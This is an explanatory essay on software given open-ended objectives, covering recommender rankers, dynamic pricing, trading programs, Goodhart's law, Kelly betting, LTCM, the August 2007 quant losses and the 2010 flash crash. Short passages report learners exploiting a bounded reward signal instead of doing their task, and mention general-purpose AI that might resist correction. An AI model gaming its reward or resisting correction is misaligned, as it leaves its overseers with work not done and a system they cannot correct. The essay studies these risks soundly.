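# Algorithms told to maximize engagement, revenue and returns: what followed and how they were limited

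## Open-ended objectives and the ways of limiting them

An open-ended objective is a goal of the form "as much X as possible", with no level of X that counts as enough. Companies have given software such goals since the 1990s, mainly for ranking content, setting prices and trading securities. People choose X and define it with a formula, and a program then searches for actions that increase it. This approach has produced some very profitable products and some well-known failures. It is often harder than it looks to establish whether the open-ended goal caused a given failure, because the goal is only one part of the system.

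### What the software maximizes

A recommender system selects and orders items for a user, usually without an explicit request. *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop, traces such systems to GroupLens, a program from the mid-1990s. GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet, to rate posts, and predicted which other posts each reader would rate highly. Few people rate what they read, so designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking, buying, commenting and watching. A typical recommender today predicts several of these behaviors for each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get a ranking score. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the page.

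Engagement is the general name for the recorded behavior on which the score is based. It differs from revenue. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that a subscription service needs its customers to stay, and that even services funded by advertising often use separate systems to choose content and advertisements. Operators still pursue engagement because without it a product has no users.

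The textbook pricing problem has a fixed stock, such as a hotel's rooms for one night, and a stream of customers who will each pay up to some unknown amount. *Dynamic Run-Out Pricing for Perishable Goods* (2026) defines the seller's task in the standard way, as choosing the prices that maximize total expected revenue. It proposes that, with k units left and n customers still to come, the seller set the price at which the next customer buys with probability k/n. A hotel with 20 rooms and 100 expected customers would set a price that one customer in five will accept. If 15 rooms remain when only 50 customers are still to come, it would lower the price to one that three in ten will accept. Ride-hailing firms' surge pricing, which raises fares when riders outnumber nearby drivers, is also a form of dynamic pricing.

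Some trading programs have the plainest open-ended goal, which is to increase the value of a portfolio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward at each step was the change in the total value of cash and shares, minus trading costs of 0.1% of each trade, and no gain was large enough to end the task. Much other trading software, such as an execution algorithm, carries out an order that someone else has decided on and stops when the order is filled. This difference matters for the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

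### Maximizing, hitting a target and having enough

A program with an open-ended objective chooses whichever available action it estimates will produce the most of some quantity, such as revenue. If it estimates 1,000,000 for one action and 1,000,001 for another, it chooses the second, however else the two differ.

A target is an instruction to bring X to a level or into a range. The economist Herbert Simon called behavior organized around such an aspiration level "satisficing." According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer behaves differently once it reaches the acceptable range, whereas a maximizer's choice does not depend on whether it has already attained the best option. Engineers often satisfice. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives the example of a design that must meet a specification, where the designers may be indifferent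 among all the designs that do. Alibaba restocks its Tmall shops the same way, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026): a neural network computes a desired level of stock, and the system orders the difference between that level and what is already on hand or on its way, or nothing if there is no shortfall.

A saturating objective has the form min(X, c). Its value rises with X up to c and then stays flat. Unlike a target, it does not penalize overshooting.

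The flat part must not rise at all, because, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, a value that merely rises more slowly at high levels still gives a program with a single objective a reason to keep maximizing. The paper suggests that a safe design might need a value that falls once the program has enough. Uncertainty causes a related difficulty, because a program that cannot be sure it has reached c can always raise its expected score a little by making success more certain.

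Bounding the reward does not guarantee that a learner will do the intended task either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examined rewards modeled on hunger, which a learner receives for reducing a need. In one run, the learner cannot gain more relief than the need it started with. Other researchers had proposed such rewards as safer to optimize, but standard learners still exploited the signal instead of doing the task, and this happened across tasks. The bound limited only how much they could gain by exploiting the signal.

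### Objective, search, permitted actions and ceilings

Arguments about "maximizers" tend to conflate four separate things: the form of the objective, how hard the program searches, what it is allowed to do, and how much of the quantity being maximized exists in the world.

Two programs can have the same objective even if one compares three options and the other compares three billion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways of deliberately weakening the search. It defines a satisficer as a program that takes the first action whose value passes a threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of actions. Given 1,000 candidate videos and a setting of 10%, it would pick one of the best 100. According to the paper, either method is unlikely to be worthwhile, because a weaker search makes the program worse at everything,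 including tasks where a strong search would have done no harm.

Most commercial systems are narrow in the actions they are permitted to take. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranker that YouTube runs on its main pages. It receives a set of candidate videos and can only put them in order. Its goal, long-term user satisfaction, has no upper limit, but it cannot commission a video or send anyone a message. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* collects similar cases. At Meta, a learning program tunes a couple of dozen parameters in an existing formula that bids for advertising slots. Meta trains it on logged data rather than in live auctions, since even a slightly poor bidder can lose millions of dollars within hours. A Chinese hotel chain let its program choose an average discount of 10, 20 or 30%, and left the allocation of rooms to a conventional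 optimizer that managers already trusted.

Practical limits on what a program can achieve are not limits in its goal, though the two are easily confused. A day has 24 hours, a hotel has a fixed number of rooms, and a trader has finite capital. A ranker that maximizes minutes still values the sixteenth hour of viewing as much as the first, and the session ends because the viewer needs sleep. Practical limits can also change, as when a trader borrows money and so increases how much the program can win or lose.

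### Three videos

Designers have three common ways to limit a program while leaving its main objective open-ended. A cap sets a fixed maximum for an action or outcome, such as a price or daily viewing time. A constraint is a condition that every choice must meet. A secondary objective is another goal, added to the main one with a weight, so that the program trades one off against the other.

Suppose a ranker must choose among three videos, and the service can estimate how long a viewer will watch each one and how likely the viewer is to regret it afterwards. The last three columns give each video's score, which is the estimated minutes watched minus λ times the probability of regret, where λ is the number of minutes of viewing the designer would give up to prevent a regret that was otherwise certain.

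| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of regret | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| B | 8 | 0.20 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

A ranker that maximizes only minutes picks A. If the service ends every session after half an hour, people watch less, but the ranker still puts A first because the cap is not part of the score. Limiting regret to at most 0.25 rules out A and leaves B as the best remaining option. With a limit of 0.1, only C qualifies. With a limit of 0.01, no option qualifies, and the designer has to decide what the page shows instead.

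With regret as a secondary objective, the choice of video depends on λ. B overtakes A when 0.3λ exceeds the two-minute difference between them, at a λ of about 6.7, and C overtakes B when 0.15λ exceeds three minutes, at a λ of 20. For these three videos, any λ between those values selects B, as does the constraint of 0.25. Adding a fourth video can make the two methods disagree. The constraint would exclude a video that people regret with probability 0.6 however long they watch it, but enough watch time can outweigh the penalty. If people watched that video for 30 minutes, it would score 24 at λ = 10, more than any of the other three.

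Under min(minutes, 5), all three videos score 5 and tie, assuming their viewing times are certain. (If the times vary, a video that averages exactly five minutes will sometimes fall short, so its average score will be below 5.) Another rule must break the tie, and if that rule is "least regret", the ranker picks C. If the cap c is 8 instead, A and B tie, C drops out, and the same rule picks B. A cap lets other considerations affect the ranking, but someone has to choose those considerations and decide how many minutes are enough.

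Working systems combine these limits. The trading program of Yang and colleagues cannot let its cash balance go negative (a constraint) or buy more than a set number of shares at a time (a cap). When an index of unusual price movements passes a threshold, an emergency rule makes the program stop buying, sell everything and wait for the market to calm. Its reward remains the change in portfolio value throughout.

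At YouTube, Wu and colleagues aim to maximize a primary reward while keeping several secondary rewards above minimum levels, and they do this by adding weighted secondary rewards to the primary one. Fixed weights were fragile because an unrelated change to the model could shift the balance. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, tested this on a ranker they had altered in a way known to lower one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.4% with a weight set by hand, but by only 2.25% with a method that retunes the weights to hold the minimum. Routine retraining moves the metric by about 0.8%. The method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy the minimum and sets a weight to zero where the ranking already does so, so the constraint doesn't reduce the primary reward until it is needed.

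Chang and colleagues identify the protected metric only as a property of the videos. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, give more detail about the system they built for the Chinese app Kuaishou, which maximizes cumulative watch time subject to lower bounds on likes, follows and shares. These are also forms of engagement, so the bounds balance one kind of engagement against another. They are a poor measure of regret, since someone who regrets a whole evening on the app may have pressed "like" a dozen times. The limit in *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) concerns the user's experience more directly. The ranker chooses whole lists and may consider only those with at most K advertisements. Here the cap does affect the choice, because it is part of the problem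 the ranker solves.

A penalty for harm can also have no effect. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, studied a score equal to the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user ends up with harmful content. In their model, the recommender never shows harmful items, and users find them only when they ignore the recommendations and look elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, every extra click makes harm less likely, so the list that maximizes clicks is best at any λ. But if what people watch changes what they want next, a ranker that ignores this change can do very badly on harm even though its formula includes a penalty for it. Methods that modeled the change performed up to 77% better than the alternatives, though only in a simulation with film ratings, where parental-guidance labels stood in for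 harm.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Minutes and clicks are proxies that a company can measure and uses in place of what it or its users care about. Partnership on AI attributes clickbait to the difference between a proxy and what it stands for. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader, and publishers learned to write headlines that drew clicks to articles readers didn't find valuable.

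The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law began as a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later.

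Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan, and how strongly it applies depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* writes the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is very weak. Picking the item with the highest M still tends to yield a good one, though not as good as it looks. If very large errors are common enough (that is, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), the highest scores come mostly from those errors. Among the top items, M and G then move in opposite directions, and pushing the measure further makes the outcome worse.

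*Embedded Agency* (2019), following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, sets out four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The proxy may be an imperfect correlate of the goal; optimization may push the system outside the range where the correlation held; the proxy may not cause the goal; or other people may game the measure. The second is harder to foresee than the first because there may be no visible problem while optimization is weak. A small trial of a new ranking formula can therefore look fine only because it hasn't optimized strongly enough to reveal the problem.

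*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that optimization itself needs a principled limit, because nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down. The argument concerns general-purpose AI that might resist correction, and it assumes that the damaging form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. It is weaker for a program that can only reorder a list and whose operator can easily change the formula. It is still a reason to distrust any claim that a proxy will remain safe because it has been safe so far.

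*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how the damage can arise even without freak errors. In its example, a platform's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is finite, which the model expresses by limiting the sum of the four squared quantities to 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If a program maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, and no quantity can fall below zero, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. It reduces well-being without being instructed to, because doing so frees attention for revenue and engagement quality.

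Under their general theorem, such losses can grow without limit only if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, so a natural floor also limits the damage. Their main remedy is to leave the proxy open-ended and have people revise it at intervals.

### Harm that the objective leaves out

Even a perfect measure of what a company and its customers want would omit the effects on everyone else, which economists call externalities. Stray and colleagues count non-users among the parties a recommender affects, alongside users, content producers and the platform. Externalities differ from the problem described by Goodhart's law because they can arise even when nothing is wrong with the measure. A trader's profit, for example, is exactly what the trader wants, but it does not include other people's losses.

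The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports results from advertising auctions at Alibaba. A bidding program raised the value of purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35% for ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords. Across a thousand competing advertisers, the same design gained only 6.3%, because each program bid up the others' costs. When the engineers added a shared reward, based on the total value across all advertisers, the gain rose to 13%. The drop from 35% to 6.3% is only suggestive because the groups of advertisers differed, but the rise to 13% is good evidence that the shared reward helped, since it was measured on the same thousand advertisers. Alibaba could add this reward because it ran the whole auction, and no single company has that control over a stock market. Yang and colleagues assume that their program's trades do not move prices,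 which is reasonable for a small account but doubtful for thousands of accounts that sell everything on the same signal.

### Does valuable work need unlimited maximization?

Safety researchers want to know how much value is lost by limiting what an AI system pursues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that AI systems carry out well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources, and suggests that this arguably gives up little of value. If that is right, businesses should move toward bounded systems out of self-interest, but if not, competition should reward those that remove the limits. Ranking, pricing and trading offer three decades of evidence, since firms in these areas had strong incentives to find out which works better.

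The deployments in the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tend to be bounded systems. Meta's bidder improved its performance metric by about 0.17% in tests on some 50 billion ad impressions each, a worthwhile gain at that scale. The ride-hailing company DiDi raised drivers' income by 1.3% with a program that supplies one term to a conventional matching method. The hotel chain gained 11.8% in revenue per available room, though its pilot covered only five hotels. Each system had an open-ended reward but few permitted actions. These results show that narrow systems can produce worthwhile gains, although companies publish their successes more readily than their failures. None of these firms ran a version with much wider powers for comparison, so we don't know how much more one would have earned.

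To blame a failure on an open-ended goal, one has to show that a bounded goal, in the same system and with the same checks missing, would have done less harm. A program with a definite finishing point can still do great damage if nothing limits its speed, and a simple rule that maximizes nothing can produce an absurd price if it has no upper limit.

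## Trading for return before 2010: leverage, ruin and crowded trades

Traders can measure money directly, so they don't need a proxy for what they want. But when outcomes are uncertain, "as much money as possible" can mean several things. Maximizing expected wealth, the most obvious reading, leads almost surely to ruin.

### Expected wealth and the Kelly stake

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a winning bet on heads returns the stake plus an equal profit. A bettor who stakes everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, so expected wealth after 20 bets is about 38 times the starting sum. But a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 bets is about 1 in 27,000. The expected value is high only because a bettor who wins them all ends up with about a million times the starting sum.

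A program that maximizes expected wealth will always stake everything, because any smaller stake lowers expected wealth. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* points out that such a program would also borrow to bet more if it could.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out an alternative. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every bet. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so after N bets with W wins and L losses, wealth has grown from V₀ to

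V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the growth rate per bet. Over many bets the share of wins settles at the probability p, and the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in log wealth from one bet. It peaks where its slope, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero, which gives f = 2p − 1, or 20% for this coin. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) uses the same method for a bet that returns r dollars per dollar staked and derives f = (pr − 1)/(r − 1), which is the expected profit per dollar divided by the profit per dollar on a win.

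| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth of actual wealth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but beyond 20% a larger stake slows actual growth. A bettor who stakes 40% will slowly lose money on a favorable coin.

Kelly's objective is still open-ended, since log wealth has no upper limit. The stake stays moderate because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain can make up for a chance of losing everything. Kelly attributed the result to compounding and not to how people value money. He wrote that a gambler who could bet one dollar a week but never reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

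The formula also needs the true odds. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the right stake is 10%, and someone who believes it is 60% and so stakes 20% will have almost no growth.

People bet badly even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 students and young finance professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated 60/40 coin. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of players went bust. Only 21% reached the $250 cap on payouts, although in simulations, betting a steady 10 to 20% of the bankroll reached it about 95% of the time. Winnings above the cap added nothing to the payout, and Haghani and Dewey advise players who discover the cap to bet less as they approach it. Without a cap, 300 flips at the Kelly stake would have had an expected value of about $3.2 million but a median of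 $10,504.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing that valuing wealth by its logarithm is one preference among many. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he conceded that over enough bets someone who maximized log wealth would almost certainly finish ahead of him, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk. At 89, he argued again in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only people who value wealth by its logarithm should maximize its long-run growth.

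Even if a strategy is nearly certain to finish ahead, people can reasonably differ in how much they mind the cases where it doesn't. Someone who dreads heavy losses more than the logarithm implies should stake less than 20% on the coin, however long the game. But someone who values the millionth dollar as much as the first can consistently stake everything.

Stiffelman calls Kelly's rule objectively optimal, citing proofs by the information theorist Thomas Cover that it maximizes long-run wealth and does well in short contests against rival strategies. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* likewise treats the logarithm as a rate of growth over time, not a preference. These are good reasons to single out the logarithm, but they don't answer Samuelson's objection. He accepted the long-run result but denied that it obliged him to follow the rule.

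Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly betting but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Kelly betting multiplied the starting sum more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but it failed to make a profit in 130, and in the worst run it lost 98%. Staking half as much cut the number of runs without a profit to 46, but the starting sum then grew a hundredfold in only one run. Ziemba recommends smaller stakes to people who want more security. For the 60/40 coin, half the Kelly stake keeps about three-quarters of the growth.

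### How trading firms limit the goal

Traders do not know their odds as a coin-flipper does, so firms have added several cruder limits to the pursuit of return.

Many people judge a strategy by its risk-adjusted return, usually the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns. The ratio helps to compare strategies but doesn't limit how much to stake on them. A bet on the 60/40 coin has a ratio of about 0.2 at any stake, because doubling the stake doubles both the average gain and the standard deviation. Other risk adjustments do affect the choice of stake, sometimes drastically. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the growth of log wealth by its volatility, and by that measure the best stake on the coin is zero.

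A position limit caps how much of one security, or one kind of security, a trader may hold. It is easy to check, but many positions that are each within their limits can still lose money at the same time.

Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely. If a portfolio has a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $10 million, its owner expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show how much more. Under a value-at-risk limit, traders may pursue any return they like as long as the estimate stays below a set amount. Because the estimate usually depends on recent price movements, traders can hold larger positions in calm markets than in turbulent ones. If volatility doubles, the value-at-risk of an unchanged portfolio roughly doubles too, and a firm already at its limit has to sell about half of its portfolio.

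A stop-loss is a rule to close or reduce a position once it has lost a set amount. Some firms have a manager carry it out, and others use a program. The emergency rule in Yang and colleagues' program was similar, but its trigger was unusual price movements rather than losses.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. Haghani, of the coin experiment, had been a partner. The fund used formulas to find pairs of securities whose prices had moved unusually far apart. If corporate bonds looked cheap beside US government bonds, for example, it bought the corporate bonds and sold borrowed government bonds, expecting the gap to narrow.

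The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996 and slightly under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 its managers returned $2.7 billion to investors, which left $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept their positions as large as before. The following August the fund held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets would use up all the capital.

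On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world moved into the safest securities. LTCM had expected the gaps to narrow, but they widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, which reduced its capital to $2.3 billion and pushed its leverage above 50 to 1. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund could not sell its huge positions without further losses.

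McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress he had feared a chain of forced sales that might stop some markets from working for days. The New York Fed called LTCM's main creditors together, and on September 23 fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. McDonough said no public money was spent or committed.

LTCM's partners made the most important decisions, including how much to borrow, while formulas identified the trades and risk models estimated the possible losses. The Working Group found that the desire to maximize returns and fees on each dollar of capital gave the partners an incentive to increase leverage, which is fairly direct evidence that the open-ended goal contributed. LTCM did have a notion of acceptable risk, since it maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as an unleveraged investment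 in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. But its models badly underestimated the risk, so a limit based on them gave little protection.

Each lender limited its own dealings with LTCM, but none effectively checked the fund's total borrowing. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that weak credit controls had let the fund grow too large, and that regulators watched individual firms but not the links between them. Many traders at the time also wanted large positions. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) recalled a senior colleague's half-joking advice, "The more you do, the more you make". The Working Group recommended more disclosure and stricter risk management by lenders, but not a legal cap on hedge funds' leverage, so lenders still decided how much the funds could borrow.

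### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Nine years later, in the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds suddenly suffered record losses. They held ordinary shares, which are much easier to sell than most of what LTCM held. Their programs bought hundreds of stocks and sold short hundreds of others (that is, sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). Because the two sides were about equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the funds.

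The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week using a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing US stocks and sold short the best, betting that these price moves would partly reverse. The second column of returns assumes $8 of positions, long and short combined, for every $1 of capital.

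| August 2007 | Unleveraged return | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday evening the leveraged version had lost more than a quarter of its capital, and on Friday it regained most of that. A fund's result for the week therefore depended on whether it changed its positions. By the figures in the table, a fund that kept its positions the same size from Tuesday to Friday would have lost 3.7% of its starting capital. A fund that resized them every evening to stay at 8:1 would have lost 7.4%, because it would have held smaller positions when prices recovered. A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have missed the recovery.

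Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had sold a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities. This caused losses at other funds that held many of the same stocks, and they cut their own positions. The calm in other markets on the first two days supports this account, as does the Friday rebound, since bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer. The evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo say repeatedly. They had no access to the funds' records and could not tell whether the first sale was forced or voluntary. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data and dated the main sell-off slightly earlier, to the morning of Monday, August 6. They also found that, starting on Wednesday, some of the traders who normally take the other side of such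 sales temporarily withdrew.

Work was divided much as it had been at LTCM. Programs selected the stocks, calculated the amounts and placed many of the orders. Managers decided how much to borrow, and they and their lenders set the limits on losses and leverage. Some managers chose to sell that week, while others had to because they had reached a lender's limit. The reconstruction does not depend on any program having malfunctioned.

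The episode also could have happened without the funds maximizing returns. As more money pursued the same trades, the test strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund leveraged 2:1 in 1998 would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 by 2007 to earn the same return. They say managers typically borrowed more to maintain the returns that investors had come to expect. Meeting a fixed target like this requires more risk as opportunities shrink. Because both this target and competition for higher returns pushed leverage up, the episode is weaker evidence against open-ended goals than LTCM is.

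### When many firms share a limit

A simplified example shows how a sensible limit on leverage can deepen a fall in prices. A fund has $10 million of capital and $80 million of shares, and its lender allows leverage of no more than 8:1. If the shares fall by 1%, the fund loses $0.8 million and its leverage rises to 8.6:1. To get back to 8:1, it must sell $5.6 million of shares, about 7% of its holdings. If it is the only fund selling, its sales barely affect the market price.

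If many funds hold the same shares under the same limit, they all sell 7% at once, and the price falls again. If their combined selling lowers the price by another 0.5%, the next round is half as large, and the total fall levels off at about 2%. If it lowers the price by 1% or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until other buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell. Stop-losses and value-at-risk limits have the same effect, since losses trigger the first and volatility triggers the second. Funds like those of 2007 must also buy back the stocks they have sold short, which raises the prices of those stocks and adds to the losses.

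Khandani and Lo call the risk cuts of that Wednesday and Thursday "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Each fund was trying to protect itself against further losses, but their combined selling caused those losses. Value-at-risk estimates based on past data could not properly capture this danger, because they take price movements as given, whereas in a crowded trade the funds' own selling moves prices. David Viniar, then finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Moves that improbable should essentially never happen, so it is more plausible that the estimates were wrong.

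A crowded trade can cause losses even when the strategy behind it is arbitrary. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. If one fund abandons this portfolio quickly, the others lose money. Central banks now have a similar worry about AI traders that learn to trade alike.

A fund can protect itself by borrowing less, but it then earns lower returns in every quiet year, and investors may leave for rivals that borrow more. Khandani and Lo argue that an agreement among funds to reduce leverage would not last, because each would gain by breaking it while the others complied. A limit on all funds would have to come from outside them, either as a common ceiling on borrowing before the fall or as a circuit breaker that pauses trading for all of them during it.

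## The 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and the limits placed on automated trading

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained almost all of them over the next 15 minutes. No news explained either move. Regulators blamed the fall on a sale by an execution algorithm, which was programmed to sell a fixed amount and did not maximize anything. The recovery began just after an exchange's software paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds, and regulators later introduced longer pauses across the US stock market.

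### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The standard account of the 2010 flash crash is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. The regulators had drawn on an early version of the researchers' analysis, so the two works are not independent.

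Share prices had been falling all day amid bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index, so selling it protects an owner of shares against a further fall. The company sold through an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

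Some of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and try to hold very little at any moment. Others were long-term investors, and arbitrageurs who bought the futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they ever did and began to sell too. They then mostly passed the same contracts to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holding grew by only about 200.

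Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders for the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price beyond a permitted range, at the time six index points either way. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does every morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

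Many individual shares and funds were still falling after the E-mini had turned. Some firms had paused their trading programs, and customers' stop-loss orders were selling to the few buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent buyers were mostly market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell. They had posted placeholder bids to meet a formal duty to quote a price, and nobody had expected trades at those prices. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

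### How volume drove the selling rate

A rule to sell 9% of recent volume normally makes a large order less disruptive, since the program sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. The rule is based on the assumption that heavy volume means many willing buyers. On May 6, much of the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought, and the program could not distinguish this from real demand.

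A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and buyers resell each contract the program sells r times within the minute. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

S′ = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + r) S]

| Resales of each contract (r) | Selling rate at which the program settles, per minute |
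|---|---|
| 0 | about 990 |
| 3 | about 1,400 |
| 6 | about 2,400 |
| 9 | 9,000 |
| 11 or more | Rises every minute until the order is complete |

The same instruction can therefore produce slow or runaway selling, depending on how other traders behave. A price limit, a limit on contracts per minute, or a minimum time for the whole order would have broken the feedback loop.

According to the joint report, Waddell & Reed had sold a similar quantity of E-minis within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. That time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, and no crash followed. On May 6 it took about 20 minutes. Markets were also calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the different checks, but the task was nearly the same.

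A price limit also has a drawback. If the program had stopped selling after a 2% fall, for example, Waddell & Reed might have kept much of its exposure while the market kept falling.

### Whose fault was it?

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the emphasis on this one order. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of the order went through while prices were rising. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

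The exchange had a reputation to protect, but both figures are informative. A program that reacts to the previous minute's volume would be expected to have a low share when volume is rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. A share of total volume also understates the order's importance when most of the other trading cancels out. Kirilenko and colleagues estimate that long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought during the fall. The program sold 35,000, about as many as that gap.

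According to CME Group, the program sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as its first 35,000, yet the market rose. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the regulators' account, because heavy selling was evidently not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present. The damage came from the order combined with a shortage of buyers willing to hold the contracts it sold.

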